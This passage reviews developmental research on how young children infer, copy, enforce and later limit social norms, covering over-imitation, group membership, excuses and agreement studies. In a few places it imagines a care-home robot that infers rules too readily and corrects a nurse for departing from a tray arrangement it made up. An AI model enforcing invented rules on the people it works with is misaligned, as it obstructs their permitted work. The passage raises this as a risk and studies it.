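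In both experiments children had two models to choose between, so the results don't show that children would ignore a peer or an unreliable adult who was the only demonstrator. Schmidt and colleagues listed this as an open question, along with what would happen if an outsider to the culture performed the act, or if the child saw it somewhere less structured than a room with a table and a box of objects. A robot in a care home would face all of these situations, since visitors, new staff and confused residents also put cups on trays.

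### The case for natural pedagogy

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely have a different explanation of how children get general knowledge from a single act. In their theory of natural pedagogy, humans have a specialized mechanism for learning from teachers. When an adult looks at a child and says her name before showing her something, these ostensive cues lead her to treat what she sees as information about how such things work in general, not just about this person and this object.

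Cues from the adult would neatly solve the problem that one act fits many hypotheses. The adult knows which parts of his behavior are worth passing on, so a learner who could follow his cues would need only one example and wouldn't have to work out for herself what matters in it. The cues are simple, and infants can respond to them before they understand any language.

Applied to norms, the theory predicts that children will copy and protest more when the adult addresses them. In the suction-cup experiment, being addressed increased neither copying nor protest. The result that fits the theory least is that 14 of 16 children protested at least once after watching a stranger who never looked at them. In the junk experiments, saying "Look!" made no difference either.

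Supporters of natural pedagogy could say that even the stranger gave teaching cues. Schmidt and colleagues anticipate this objection, acknowledging that he sat near the child and handled toy-like objects with an obvious attitude toward them. He also raised his finger as he worked, as teachers do, though the researchers classified the gesture as non-ostensive. They answer that the theory has always emphasized eye contact and the use of the child's name, and that recognizing the objects had its effect with or without those cues. If the stranger's finger and hums were enough to start the mechanism, it is also odd that they worked so much better than the inventor's repeated eye contact and use of the child's name.

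A better reply might be that the addressed children in the inventing condition had little reason to expect a lesson from an adult who said their name and then wondered aloud what he was holding. This could explain why only nine of those 16 children protested, but not why some children learned from the stranger.

Supporters could also point out that the theory is about general knowledge, of which norms are only one kind. Ostensive cues may help a child conclude that all boards of this type work the same way, but a protest against Max on the same board does not measure that. The suction-cup experiment was also small, with 32 children on each side of the comparison. Given how much their scores varied, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could have missed an effect of being addressed that was up to half as large as the effect of recognizing the objects.

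Butler and colleagues (2015) provide the best evidence for a modest version of the theory. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, three-year-olds protested with or without teaching cues but kept protesting for longer after a teaching demonstration. Children can therefore very probably learn general norms without being taught, though it remains plausible that teaching makes the norms they infer more robust.

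### Presenting a choice as a preference

If children assume that acts follow norms unless they learn otherwise, an adult might cancel that assumption by saying he just feels like doing it this way. Li and colleagues come closest to testing this, although they used spoken endorsements instead of demonstrations.

In one study, researchers invited 104 American children, aged about three and a half, to help set up a pretend tea party. Each child received a sticker that made them a member of a group called "Duke" and said which plate, cup, tea and snack they would like to use. They then watched what they believed was a live video call with either an adult or a six-year-old girl. For each item, the person on the screen rejected three options and chose a fourth, usually a less appealing one such as the vegetable snack. The person explained two of the choices by saying "For tea parties at Duke, we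 always use this kind of snack" or its equivalent, and the other two by saying "For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack." Neither explanation included a statement that anyone should do anything.

The children switched from their own choice to the endorsed item about 28% of the time after the norm wording, which was above chance, and 18% of the time after the preference wording, which was not. If anything, the scoring understated the effect of the norm wording, because Li and colleagues counted children who had wanted the endorsed item from the start as not conforming, and this happened more often with the norm wording (13 times, compared with eight).

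So wording a choice as a preference appears to remove most of its influence on three-year-olds. Li and colleagues can't say which words were responsible, because the two sentences differ in whether they mention the group, use "we" or "I", say "always" or "today", and refer to a kind of snack or a single snack. They also can't say much about whether it mattered who was speaking. Children conformed to the adult in an average of 1.13 of four choices and to the girl in 0.71, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they estimate they would have needed 128 children to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. The girl may also have had some authority, because she was older than the participants and an adult host repeated what she said.

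The experiment does not show that preference wording stops children from enforcing a rule. At the end of each session a puppet went against the endorsements, and children protested only 6% of the time. In the suction-cup experiment, they protested in more than 60% of tasks after a confident adult had said nothing about what people do. Protest was possibly so low at the tea party because most children there had not adopted the endorsed item themselves, and children in the suction-cup experiment almost never enforced an act they had not copied. To test preference wording properly, researchers would have to add it to a demonstration that children normally enforce. For example, the adult could say that he just feels like pushing the block with a suction cup today.

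### How the cues rank

The evidence is strongest for intention. When an act looks accidental, children largely or entirely stop treating it as a norm, and the light box experiment found a similar pattern using a different method.

The second most important feature is whether the adult seems to know the objects. This had a large effect, but the evidence comes from one experiment with 64 children, and the results with junk objects suggest that it may work mainly by contrast with an adult who seems lost. The demonstrator's age and reliability rank a little lower, because children in those studies always had a better model to prefer. Both may also be signs that a person knows what to do.

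The wording of a preference or a group practice ranks below these features. The tea-party experiment was larger than the suction-cup experiment, but its effect was modest and concerned what children chose for themselves, not what they demanded of others. Ostensive cues rank last as a reason to infer a norm, because they made no detectable difference in either the suction-cup or the junk experiments. They may well affect how firmly a child holds on to a norm after inferring it.

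## Why children copy and demand unnecessary actions

The suction cup was an odd way to move a block, but it worked. Children also copy steps that visibly achieve nothing, a behavior psychologists call over-imitation. An adult who deliberately does something useless presumably has another reason for it, possibly a rule. Over-imitation is therefore an obvious place to look for children who infer norms too readily, although a child can also copy a useless step for reasons unrelated to rules.

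In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) compared 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 three- and four-year-olds at two Scottish nurseries. A human demonstrator poked a tool into a hole in the top of a box, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out a reward, which was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children. A barrier under the top hole kept the tool away from the reward, so the first step was useless. The barrier was visible when the box was transparent, but not when it was opaque.

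Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box copied the useless step, and a median of 59% of their pokes went into the top hole. When the same chimpanzees moved on to the transparent box, the median fell to 6%. The children copied the useless step with both boxes.

The children copied even though Horner and Whiten had tried to remove the pressure to do so. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying, and they were eager to show how well they could do it. In the main study, the experimenter told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, and then left the room. Horner and Whiten suggested that children may be more susceptible to cultural conventions than chimpanzees are. But they recorded only what the children did with the box, and the chimpanzees watched a human demonstrator rather than another chimpanzee. The children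 also watched three demonstrations before their first turn, so they were not learning from a single example.

### Three explanations

Suppose an adult taps a box with a stick, opens its door and takes out a toy, and a child then taps the box before opening it.

A child who copies an adult's tapping may think that it helps to get the toy out. Lyons and colleagues, who coined the term over-imitation in 2007, proposed that children automatically treat whatever an adult does on purpose as part of what causes the result. This would usually serve them well, because most deliberate acts have a purpose and children can't see inside most devices. If this explanation is right, a child who sees someone get the toy without tapping should realize that the tap was unnecessary.

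According to the affiliation explanation, the child knows that the tap does nothing but copies it because she wants to please the adult or be like him. If so, she should copy more when he is present, and she has no obvious reason to care whether a puppet taps the box.

In the normative explanation, she also knows that the tap doesn't open the door. She thinks tapping is part of how the activity is done, just as using the feet is part of soccer even though carrying the ball would be easier. She should therefore object when someone leaves out the tap, even if that person gets the toy.

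Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) point out in *Why do children overimitate?* that all three explanations predict copying. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to look at when children stop copying and what they demand of other people.

### Does the child think the step works?

Some striking evidence supports the causal explanation. Lyons and colleagues taught children to recognize "silly" actions, checked that they could tell these from useful ones, and told them not to do any silly ones. The children still copied useless steps, even when this made them keep losing a race against an orangutan puppet. But *'Over-imitation'* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 studies, suggests that the children may have taken the useless steps for rules of the race and been trying to play fair.

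Another of Lyons's experiments is harder to explain unless children believe the useless actions help get the reward out. Five-year-olds watched an adult perform useless actions on a second container next to the one holding the reward. The children copied these actions when a bridge joined the two containers, but when the bridge was broken, they performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. The bridge should not have mattered if they were copying to please the adult or follow a rule.

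Other children copied steps they didn't think were necessary. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, found that five- to eight-year-olds copied useless actions even with simple, familiar objects. Copying increased with age, and those who copied an action were more likely to call it silly afterward. The review describes work by Nielsen and colleagues in which children copied useless actions that the adult performed only after reaching the goal, when the actions could no longer have helped.

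Many children may have no definite belief about whether a useless step helps cause the result or is required by a rule. In 2011, Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds why they were going to perform such a step. Many said they didn't know, although they could explain the necessary step. Many were also unsure whether they needed the useless step to get the reward. A child who is unsure might copy everything as a precaution.

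Children also leave out steps that look accidental, as the causal explanation predicts. So although children in the junk experiments protested less after an accident, this doesn't by itself show that they were thinking about rules.

### Copying to be like someone

Nielsen and Blank (2011) had children watch two adults open a container, only one of whom added useless steps. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Children performed the useless steps if the adult who had used them stayed, but not if that adult had left. They had seen that the steps were unnecessary, so a mistaken causal belief can't explain the difference. Affiliation can explain it, but so can a norm, since a child might reasonably think that whoever hands over the container decides how it should be used.

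In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten and colleagues (2016) tested visitors to Edinburgh Zoo who did not know they were in an experiment. Most of the children and adults copied the useless steps of a stranger who put no pressure on them and did not appear to be showing them anything. This makes it hard to explain the copying as an attempt to please someone. Whiten and colleagues think that a habit of copying everything first and refining it later fits their results better than social explanations do. The results count less against the normative explanation than against affiliation, because three-year-olds also enforced the suction-cup act after watching a stranger who ignored them. However, the zoo study measured only copying, so it can't show whether the visitors thought the steps were required.

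The demonstrator's character also seems to matter little at first. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), children copied antisocial and prosocial people equally, and preferred the prosocial person's method only once they knew more than one way to do the task. Perhaps affiliation helps children choose between methods they already know, and has less to do with why they copy an unfamiliar one.

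### Objecting after the bell has rung

The three explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when a puppet skips the useless step and still succeeds. In *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative and enforce their performance*, Kenward (2012) found that children objected to the omission even after the puppet had reached the goal, which would have shown any child who thought the step was necessary that it wasn't.

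Keupp and colleagues extended this work in a 2013 experiment with 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds. In one of its three games, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. Turning the clock hand had no effect on the marble. Every child saw the sequence twice.

The adult presented the sequence in one of two ways. In the goal condition, she said that she was going to ring the bell. In the method condition, she first showed the child that the apparatus could ring the bell, then said that she was going to do something else, "daxing", and performed the same sequence. This made using the clock hand part of a named activity, not just a step toward ringing the bell.

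After each child had a turn, a puppet played twice, once with the clock hand and once without, and rang the bell both times. Children objected in 29% of the turns in which the puppet left out the useless step, and about half of them did so at least once. They hardly ever objected when it performed the step. These figures exclude vague protests such as a bare "No!", and 84% of the remaining objections used the language of rules.

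Children objected more in the method condition, both overall and after the bell had rung. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation left unexplained by other factors, or 6% for the later objections. But the children's own copying did not differ reliably between conditions. All of them copied the useless step at least once on their first turns, and all but one did so again after seeing the puppet succeed without it, although the overall rate dropped. Presenting the sequence differently therefore changed what children demanded of the puppet without detectably changing what they did themselves, which is a strong reason not to count copied steps as inferred norms.

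The experiment also avoids some problems that Brandl and colleagues found in earlier protest studies. In the goal condition, the puppet said it would ring the bells and then rang them, so children could not have been reacting to a mismatch between its words and actions. Such a mismatch might still explain why they objected more in the method condition, where the puppet said it would dax. The adult looked away while the puppet played, so she wasn't visibly ignoring its mistake, though children may still have been defending her way of doing things.

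The design has a weakness: the adult asked after every turn whether the puppet had played correctly, so any child could have worked out by the second game that the session was about correctness. In both conditions, five-year-olds called the omission wrong and the full sequence right more often than they would have by guessing. Three-year-olds did not do so in either condition, and mostly called both correct. Keupp and colleagues suspect that the question was too demanding for the three-year-olds, since children of that age often act on distinctions they can't yet put into words. That is plausible, but it leaves protest as the only evidence for the age group that matters most here.

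Supporters of the other explanations could add assumptions to account for children's objections. Children might believe that the clock hand has a hidden, magical effect, although Keupp and colleagues see no sign of such beliefs. Or a child who wants to be like the adult might think that everyone else should be like the adult too. But that is a normative belief, so the affiliation explanation would work only by relying on the normative explanation.

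### Changing the task and raising the cost

If children see a useless step as part of an activity, they should care less about it when doing something else. In *Over-imitation is not automatic* (Keupp, Behne and colleagues, 2015), an adult demonstrated a sequence of actions under a made-up name, then asked 32 preschoolers either to do the named activity or just to get the result, such as putting the remaining pieces into a puzzle. Children performed the useless step less often when asked just to get the result. In a second study, children also criticized a puppet less for skipping the step.

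An automatic causal belief can't explain this, because the mechanism was the same whatever the adult called the task. General affection for the adult doesn't explain it well either, though a child who wants to please her might listen carefully to what she asks for. The finding fits best with the idea that children remember both a short way to reach the goal and a longer activity that includes the useless step, then work out which one the situation calls for.

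In a 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues, the unnecessary step sometimes destroyed something valuable that belonged to the experimenter. As Hoehl and colleagues describe it, children then copied the step less, whether the adult had presented the sequence as a convention or as a means to an end. Their objections also changed. They had criticized a puppet for leaving out the step when it was harmless, but now they had reason to criticize the puppet for performing it.

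This is hard to reconcile with the idea that children simply want others to do what they have seen an adult do, because the adult also performed the destructive step. The children seem to have weighed an arbitrary convention against a norm they already knew, which forbids ruining other people's things. This is an important safeguard for a child who infers rules easily, but it works only when she can see the damage.

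### How well each explanation holds up

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that causal, affiliative and normative reasoning all contribute to over-imitation, and that none of them explains every case. They are right about copying. The broken bridge shows that causal beliefs affect which steps children copy, and the two adults with one container show that who is in the room also affects copying. But the causal explanation cannot account for children's objections once the puppet has succeeded without the step, and affiliation gives a child no reason to correct a puppet unless she also thinks that others ought to follow the adult. Only the normative explanation predicts these objections without a further assumption. Its weakness is that about half of the children in the 2013 experiment never clearly objected, although all of them had copied.

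Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, list many small differences in procedure between experiments that could affect the results, so comparisons need caution. Some experimenters tell children to do the task however they want, while others only encourage them to try. Many tasks offer a reward, which may make some children more eager to copy everything. A child who taps a box once usually gets the same score as one who taps it five times, even when the adult tapped three times, so the scores are a poor measure of how exactly children copy.

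Their criticism also applies to an apparent conflict between two findings. Copying disappeared when the bridge was broken, but children freely copied the action with the clock hand, although nothing connected it to the bell. Lyons and colleagues left the children alone and warned them against silly actions, whereas Keupp and colleagues kept an adult in the room and gave no such warning. Social pressure may explain the difference, as Hoehl and colleagues suggest, but the games differed too. We can be more confident that presenting the sequence as a method had an effect, because Keupp and colleagues compared children who played the same games with the same puppet.

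Over-imitation also doesn't develop the same way everywhere. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study by Berl and Hewlett (2015) in the Central African Republic, in which four- to seven-year-old children from the Aka, a hunter-gatherer community, hardly over-imitated. Aka adults did over-imitate, and so did children from the neighboring Ngandu. So not all children need a strong early tendency to copy useless steps to learn their community's norms.

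### False norms and faithful copying

Much of this research provides no evidence that children inferred a norm, let alone a false one. The studies with the transparent box, the race with the orangutan and the visitors at the zoo all show people copying faithfully, but participants never had to judge someone else's way of doing the task. Children can also copy because they have trouble planning. In a study by Freier and colleagues, children saw useless actions in familiar routines such as making a sandwich. Five-year-olds copied fewer of these actions than three-year-olds did, and the copying almost disappeared when the researchers helped the children plan. The children who copied had apparently lost track of which steps the routine needed.

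The objections in the 2013 method condition suggest that children had inferred a norm, but it is less clear that they were wrong. The adult had introduced daxing as an activity of its own and turned the clock hand both times, so a child who concluded that this was part of daxing had understood her correctly.

The goal condition provides better evidence of a false norm. The adult had said only that she was going to ring the bells, and the puppet rang them. Some children still insisted on the clock hand, although the adult hadn't mentioned it and the bells could be rung without it. Keupp and colleagues suggest that promiscuous normativity may explain this. The goal condition was still a weaker test than the junk experiments, because the children had seen an adult deliberately demonstrate the useless step twice.

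### Rules that children make up themselves

All of these children had an adult to learn from. In *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) tested children without a demonstrator. They asked 128 five-year-olds to invent a way to play with a toy while puppet peers were present. Some children worked out a way to play together with the puppets. Some invented one by themselves and then played it with the puppets, while those in the solo condition both invented it and played it alone. A new puppet then arrived and used the toy differently.

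The five-year-olds protested at similar rates in all conditions. In a second study, 64 three-year-olds also enforced ways of playing they had made up, though less often than the older children. Whether the instructions asked for a game with rules or just a way to play made no apparent difference at either age.

In *Children's developing understanding of social norms*, Tomasello (2025) had argued that children who create game rules see them as binding on everyone concerned, which suggests that they think norms get their force from agreement and not just from adult authority. The solo condition in a study Tomasello co-wrote weakens this argument. The solo children had agreed on nothing with anyone, but they protested about as often as children who had made an agreement. If the 128 children were divided evenly among the four conditions, each condition had only 32 children, so the study could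 have missed a modest effect of agreement.

When children had jointly invented the way of playing, they shared a standard as a small group, and at worst they applied it too broadly by holding a newcomer to it. In the solo condition there was no group and therefore no norm, so a child who told the new puppet that it was playing wrongly was enforcing a norm that did not exist.

The solo result is also a problem for the idea that children infer norms from the actions of competent adults. These children had no adult's act to interpret, and they knew that the way of playing was arbitrary in at least one sense, because they had just made it up. Heyes's explanation fits well, since a child who has just played one way may find a different way jarring without inferring anything about what a group expects. She may also think that inventing a game entitles her to decide how others play it, and people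 often accept this. Researchers could test this by having a puppet invent the way of playing while the child watches, and seeing whether she defends the puppet's invention as firmly as her own.

Competence still matters under either possibility, because children in the suction-cup experiment protested more when the adult seemed to know the objects. But it is more likely to affect how firmly children hold to a way of doing something, or which of two ways they favor, than to make them look for a right way at all. They may begin by treating the first way they learn or invent as the right one, then revise it based on what they notice about other people. A robot with the same starting assumption could correct a nurse for departing from a tray arrangement that the robot had made up.

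## How children limit, weaken or drop an inferred rule

Children who infer rules too readily can still get along with others if they confine each rule to the right places and people, or give it up when nobody else follows it. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler and colleagues argue that a wrong first guess at a norm does a child little harm, provided she drops it quickly when the evidence goes against it. If she keeps insisting on a norm that doesn't exist, she risks being rebuked or even losing her playmates.

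### Where a rule applies

Three-year-olds can limit a rule to the setting where it applies. In *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) used familiar objects in the ordinary way at one location and gave them special functions in a game at another. A third party then used the objects in the ordinary way at one of the locations. Three-year-olds objected in normative language when this happened at the game location, where it broke the rules, but not at the other. Two-year-olds did not reliably distinguish between the locations. Nobody had to announce which activity was under way, so the children weren't simply reacting to someone who said one thing and did another.

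Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009), in *Normativity and context in young children's pretend play*, found something similar with make-believe games. In their first study, 24 three-year-olds drew with a pen alongside an adult and Max, the puppet. Max left, and the adult and child pretended that the pen was a toothbrush. When Max returned, the adult told him about the toothbrush game. Max said either that he would play it or that he would rather draw, and in both cases he then drew with the pen. Children intervened in 44% of trials when he had said he would play the toothbrush game, and in 2% when he had said he would rather draw.

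Max's announcement might explain that difference, so Wyman and colleagues ran a second study in which place and clothing marked the games. Another 24 three-year-olds played two pretend games at tables about a meter apart, wearing a different hat for each. The same object, such as a yellow stick, stood for something different at each table. A puppet, Lola, then joined one game without saying what she was going to do. She performed the same pretend action whichever game she joined, and children protested only when the action belonged to the other game.

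In all of these experiments, the adult had shown the children both settings before the puppet's turn, so the children knew where the rule stopped. The results show that three-year-olds can respect a boundary they have seen, but the experiments did not test where they would draw one after watching one act at one table.

### Whom a rule covers

Experiments on group membership come closer to answering that question. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, tested 64 three-year-olds, half of them with the suction-cup game and the three other tasks from the 2011 experiment. The adult, the child and Max wore matching bracelets and were "Daxos". A second puppet, Henri, wore a different bracelet, spoke with a French accent and introduced himself as a "Fendi" from far away. The adult said "We do it like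 this!" and pushed the block with the suction cup. Then either Max or Henri lifted the board.

Children protested against Max in an average of 1.81 of the four games, but against Henri in only 0.56. The other half of the children watched one of the puppets destroy things the adult had made, for instance by popping a balloon she had drawn a flower on. They protested about equally against Max (1.81) and Henri (1.75).

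The children might have thought that "we" excluded Henri, or that he hadn't understood the adult. Schmidt and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 32 more three-year-olds, in which the outsider had no foreign accent and the adult said only "Look what I have here!" before each act. She also dropped the humming and the closing flourish. Children still protested more against the insider, on average in 2.06 of the four games, compared with 0.75 for the outsider.

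This follow-up is the best evidence about how far children extend a rule inferred from one act. The adult did not name the act or use any rule language, but the children held a member of their own group to the rule and mostly let the outsider do as he liked. Norms of this kind therefore apply to everyone within the group, but not generally to outsiders.

The children were also doing more than helping their friend to play properly. When a puppet made a practical mistake, such as pressing on a music box instead of turning its crank, they corrected insiders and outsiders about equally often. In the games, more than two-thirds of the children who protested against the insider clearly disapproved of what he did, rather than only showing him how to do it.

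Children did not always exempt the outsider from the rule. In each experiment, six of the 16 children who watched him corrected him at least once. The adult had also taken care to point out who was a Daxo and who wasn't. Children may distinguish less sharply between members and outsiders when there are no bracelets to show who belongs to the group.

The contrast with moral norms is uncertain. Schmidt and colleagues found a group difference for games and none for destruction, but this doesn't establish that the two patterns differ. A rough calculation from their averages puts that difference at about 1.2 tasks, with a standard error of 0.7, which is not significant at the usual threshold. The children also presumably knew already that they shouldn't wreck other people's things, whereas the games were new to them.

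### Excuses and seriousness

People can also break a rule because they have no choice. *Children protest moral and conventional violations more when they believe actions are freely chosen* (Josephs, Kushnir and colleagues, 2016) tested 48 American three- and four-year-olds with a marble run that had two levers. Half the children learned a sorting game in which red marbles went into a red box and yellow marbles into a yellow one. A red marble reached its box only if the player pulled both levers. For the other half, some marbles belonged to a friend who would be sad to lose them, and these disappeared unless the player pulled both levers.

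A puppet called Bilbo sometimes pulled both levers, sometimes pulled only one although he could have reached the other, and sometimes pulled only one because his hands were tied together. Each child saw all three twice.

| What Bilbo did | Protest in the sorting game (of 2 trials) | Protest over the friend's marbles (of 2 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Pulled both levers | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Pulled one, with hands tied | 0.54 | 0.29 |
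| Pulled one, with hands free | 0.83 | 0.83 |

When the friend's marbles were at stake, children objected to the bound puppet hardly more than to one that had done everything right. They excused it less in the sorting game. Josephs and colleagues' explanation is that moral criticism is aimed at the person, who is not to blame if he couldn't help it, whereas a red marble in the yellow box is in the wrong place whether or not the puppet was bound. This may also be why the Turkish children described earlier used rule language about a puppet that was physically unable to assemble the bat.

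An excuse of this kind leaves the rule's scope unchanged, because the child can believe that the rule applies to Bilbo and that he broke it, and still see no reason to reproach him. Harm can likewise outweigh a rule without cancelling it, as when children in the experiment by Keupp and colleagues stopped defending a useless step that destroyed someone's property.

The kind of norm also affects how children object. Explicit criticism or correction made up 13% of the protest over the friend's marbles and 49% of the protest in the sorting game. Josephs and colleagues point out that "Don't hit him!" needs no explanation, but someone who breaks an arbitrary rule may need to be told what the rule is. A researcher who counted only explicit criticism and correction would wrongly conclude that these children cared more about sorting than about the friend.

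Three-year-olds seem to react about as strongly to conventional violations as to moral ones. In *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norm violations* (Hardecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016), 224 children across two studies saw someone break the rules of a game or commit a moral transgression, either against the child or against someone who was absent. Three- and five-year-olds protested against both kinds of violation, but only the five-year-olds told on the wrongdoer mainly for moral violations and showed more emotion about them. If the result with the bracelets holds up, children realize that moral norms apply to more people than conventional ones do before they treat breaking them as more serious.

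### When other people do it differently

Butler and colleagues tested whether a child's rule weakens when others ignore it. An adult said "Now I'm daxing" and pushed a block into a gutter with a paddle on a stick, while 48 children who had recently turned three watched. A second activity, "meeking", involved lifting a bell into a can with a hook. As in the suction-cup experiment, the adult addressed half of the children and ignored the rest. Five animal puppets then took turns at the activity, and all of them used the same method, which differed from the adult's.

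Whether the adult had addressed the children made no difference to how they treated the first puppet. With the second puppet, the children who had been addressed used rule language in an average of 0.42 of the two activities, compared with 0.13 for the others. Butler and colleagues again found no reliable difference from the third puppet on. Orders and gestures were about equally common in the two groups even with the second puppet (0.58 and 0.54), so the effect was specific to rule language.

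The children may have stopped objecting because five puppets that all lifted the board gave them good reason to doubt that people must use the paddle. Children who had had a lesson had more reason to keep believing it. But children may also have stopped because they were bored, or because correcting one puppet evidently did nothing to change what the next one did. Boredom alone can't explain why the children who had had a lesson persisted longer, though it could account for much of the later silence. It would help to know how the children themselves played after the fifth puppet. If they still reached for the paddle, they may still have believed in the rule even though they had stopped enforcing it.

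Children in that experiment learned one way of acting before they met the alternative, but in the 2023 study by Hardecker and colleagues, some children saw people disagree from the start. The researchers showed 180 four- and five-year-olds videos of other children dropping balls into a box with three colored tubes. One group saw three children each put a ball into the same tube. A second group also saw a fourth child put three balls into a different tube. A third group saw only two children, who chose different tubes and put three balls into them. Three puppets then used one tube each, and the child had the last turn.

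After watching a unanimous majority, 78% of children chose the majority's tube. With one dissenter, only 38% did, and 48% chose the dissenter's. Children who had seen a unanimous majority also objected when a puppet used a tube that nobody had chosen. Those who had seen a dissenter objected more to a puppet that used the majority's tube than to one that copied the dissenter, although this difference was only just significant.

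A single dissenter therefore led some children to replace the rule rather than relax it. Hardecker and colleagues looked at each child's protests, advice to the puppets and own choice together. Among the children who had seen the dissenter and whose behavior formed a clear enough pattern, seven replaced the rule with another by treating the dissenter as right, four treated the majority as right, and three relaxed the rule by accepting both.

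The dissenter may have been unusually persuasive. To match the number of balls in the majority's demonstration, the researchers had the dissenter choose the same tube three times in a row, which could have looked like expertise. The participants also chose their own tube only after watching the puppets use all three, so the copying rates don't reflect the videos alone. The experimenter promised everyone a surprise if they all picked the "correct" color, so a child who wanted the surprise had a reason to correct the puppets even if she didn't think there was a norm. Even so, only 42 of the 180 children protested, so the evidence about enforcement comes from a minority.

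### Rules that people agree on

Disagreement might matter even more if the rule doesn't exist until people agree on it. In *Young Children Understand the Role of Agreement in Establishing Arbitrary Norms* (2016), Schmidt, Rakoczy and colleagues had 64 three-year-olds help four puppets make a rule. One puppet proposed, for example, that a toy ladybug may sleep in one box but not the other, and two more agreed. The fourth puppet either agreed, argued for the other box, slept through the discussion, or said it wasn't taking part. Later, this puppet put the ladybug in the forbidden box.

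Children objected in the language of rules in 0.94 of the four games when the puppet had agreed, but in only 0.13 to 0.19 when it had not, whatever the reason.

Children were lenient toward the sleeping puppet, yet they corrected Max, who had also been "asleep" during the suction-cup demonstration. Schmidt and colleagues note that young children tend to treat rules they get from adults as objective facts that even an ignorant person should respect. The group had plainly just made up the ladybug's rule. If this difference explains the leniency, then where a child thinks a rule comes from affects whom she holds to it. Someone who sees a single act can't tell whether anybody agreed to the rule behind it, and three-year-olds apparently assume that the rule already existed.

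In a second experiment, 32 other three-year-olds saw nine of the ten players, including themselves, favor one box and a lone puppet favor the other. Then either the dissenter or a puppet that had agreed used the forbidden box. Children never used rule language against the dissenter and used it in an average of 0.44 of the four games against the puppet that had agreed, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that for three-year-olds, any dissent prevents a norm from coming into force for anyone.

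That is a strong conclusion to draw from two groups of 16. The averages weakly suggest another possibility, that the rule binds only those who agreed to it. The drop from 0.94 in the first experiment to 0.44 in the second is also small enough to be due to chance. The experiments do make it unlikely that three-year-olds think a majority can bind a dissenter. Schmidt and colleagues cite research by Helwig in which children did not prefer majority rule for political decisions until about age nine.

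Agreement does not always matter this much. The five-year-olds in the study by Wolf and colleagues invented a way of playing on their own, then enforced it on a puppet that had not agreed to it. Those children had worked out how to use a toy, whereas the ladybug's rule was only about which of two similar boxes to use. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that children may have been more tolerant because the ladybug's rule was so obviously arbitrary.

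Agreeing on a new rule is also different from changing an old one. Wyman and colleagues describe the psychologist Jean Piaget's view that children under about ten see conventional rules as universal and unchangeable. The experiments with tables and bracelets are strong evidence against the idea that children see these rules as universal. They provide much less evidence about whether children think rules can be changed, because no one in them tried to change a rule that was already in force.

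### From one behavior to another

A learner can also generalize from the behavior she has seen to other kinds of behavior. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, studied this with 99 children aged nine to eleven in the Boston area. The children watched a slideshow of eleven scenes from an invented "Neighborhood X". In one version, residents threw away their litter, returned dropped money and cleaned up graffiti. In the other, the same actors littered, pocketed the money and sprayed the graffiti.

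The children then estimated how many people in the neighborhood would do various things, including three that were not in the slideshow: recycling, carrying groceries for an elderly neighbor, and keeping a package meant for another household. Children who had seen the bad neighborhood expected worse behavior in these cases too.

The children also acted on what they had inferred when they divided 13 quarters between themselves and an unknown child from Neighborhood X. Those who had seen the good version gave a median of six quarters, and those who had seen the bad version gave a median of five. The slideshow had no detectable effect on how much they later helped the researchers with a tedious coding task, so its effect seems to have been limited to the neighborhood. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that some children may have given less to punish a child they expected to be selfish.

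The children inferred regularities in behavior, although Schroeder and colleagues call them "descriptive norms". When asked how acceptable each behavior was, the children did not change their answers after the slideshow. They had learned that people in the bad neighborhood litter, but they had not concluded that littering is all right there.

The study shows that older children can generalize from a brief look at a place, and that they don't let the result override a norm they already hold. It doesn't show that ten-year-olds have stopped inferring "ought" from "is", the inference three-year-olds make with a snail shell and a piece of wood. The older children already had firm views on littering and theft, while the younger ones had none on snail shells. A fair comparison would show ten-year-olds something they had no opinion about.

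### Scope and strength

The experiments differ in how the child came to know the rule, which matters for a learner with only one example.

| What made children object less | Age | How the child learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Being at another location (Rakoczy and colleagues, 2009) | 3, but not 2 | Saw the objects' uses at both locations |
| Staying out of a pretend game (Wyman and colleagues) | 3 | Played a game that the adult had named |
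| Belonging to another group (Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) | 3 | Saw one act, in the follow-up without a name or rule language |
| Having no choice (Josephs and colleagues) | 3 and 4 | Learned the rule, then answered questions about it before every trial |
| Repeated deviation (Butler and colleagues) | 3 | Saw one act that the adult had named |
| Not having agreed (Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) | 3 | Heard a spoken proposal |

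The ages are mostly those the researchers chose to test. Only the experiment with two locations found a younger group that failed, so some of the other limits may appear before age three.

These results may mean that a child remembers more than "this is how one does it". She also seems to keep track of whom the rule covers, where it applies, and how sure she is about it. Her certainty can vary separately from the rule's scope. A child may be certain about the suction cup and still let Henri lift the board. Children whom the adult had addressed insisted for longer but were no more likely to object in the first place.

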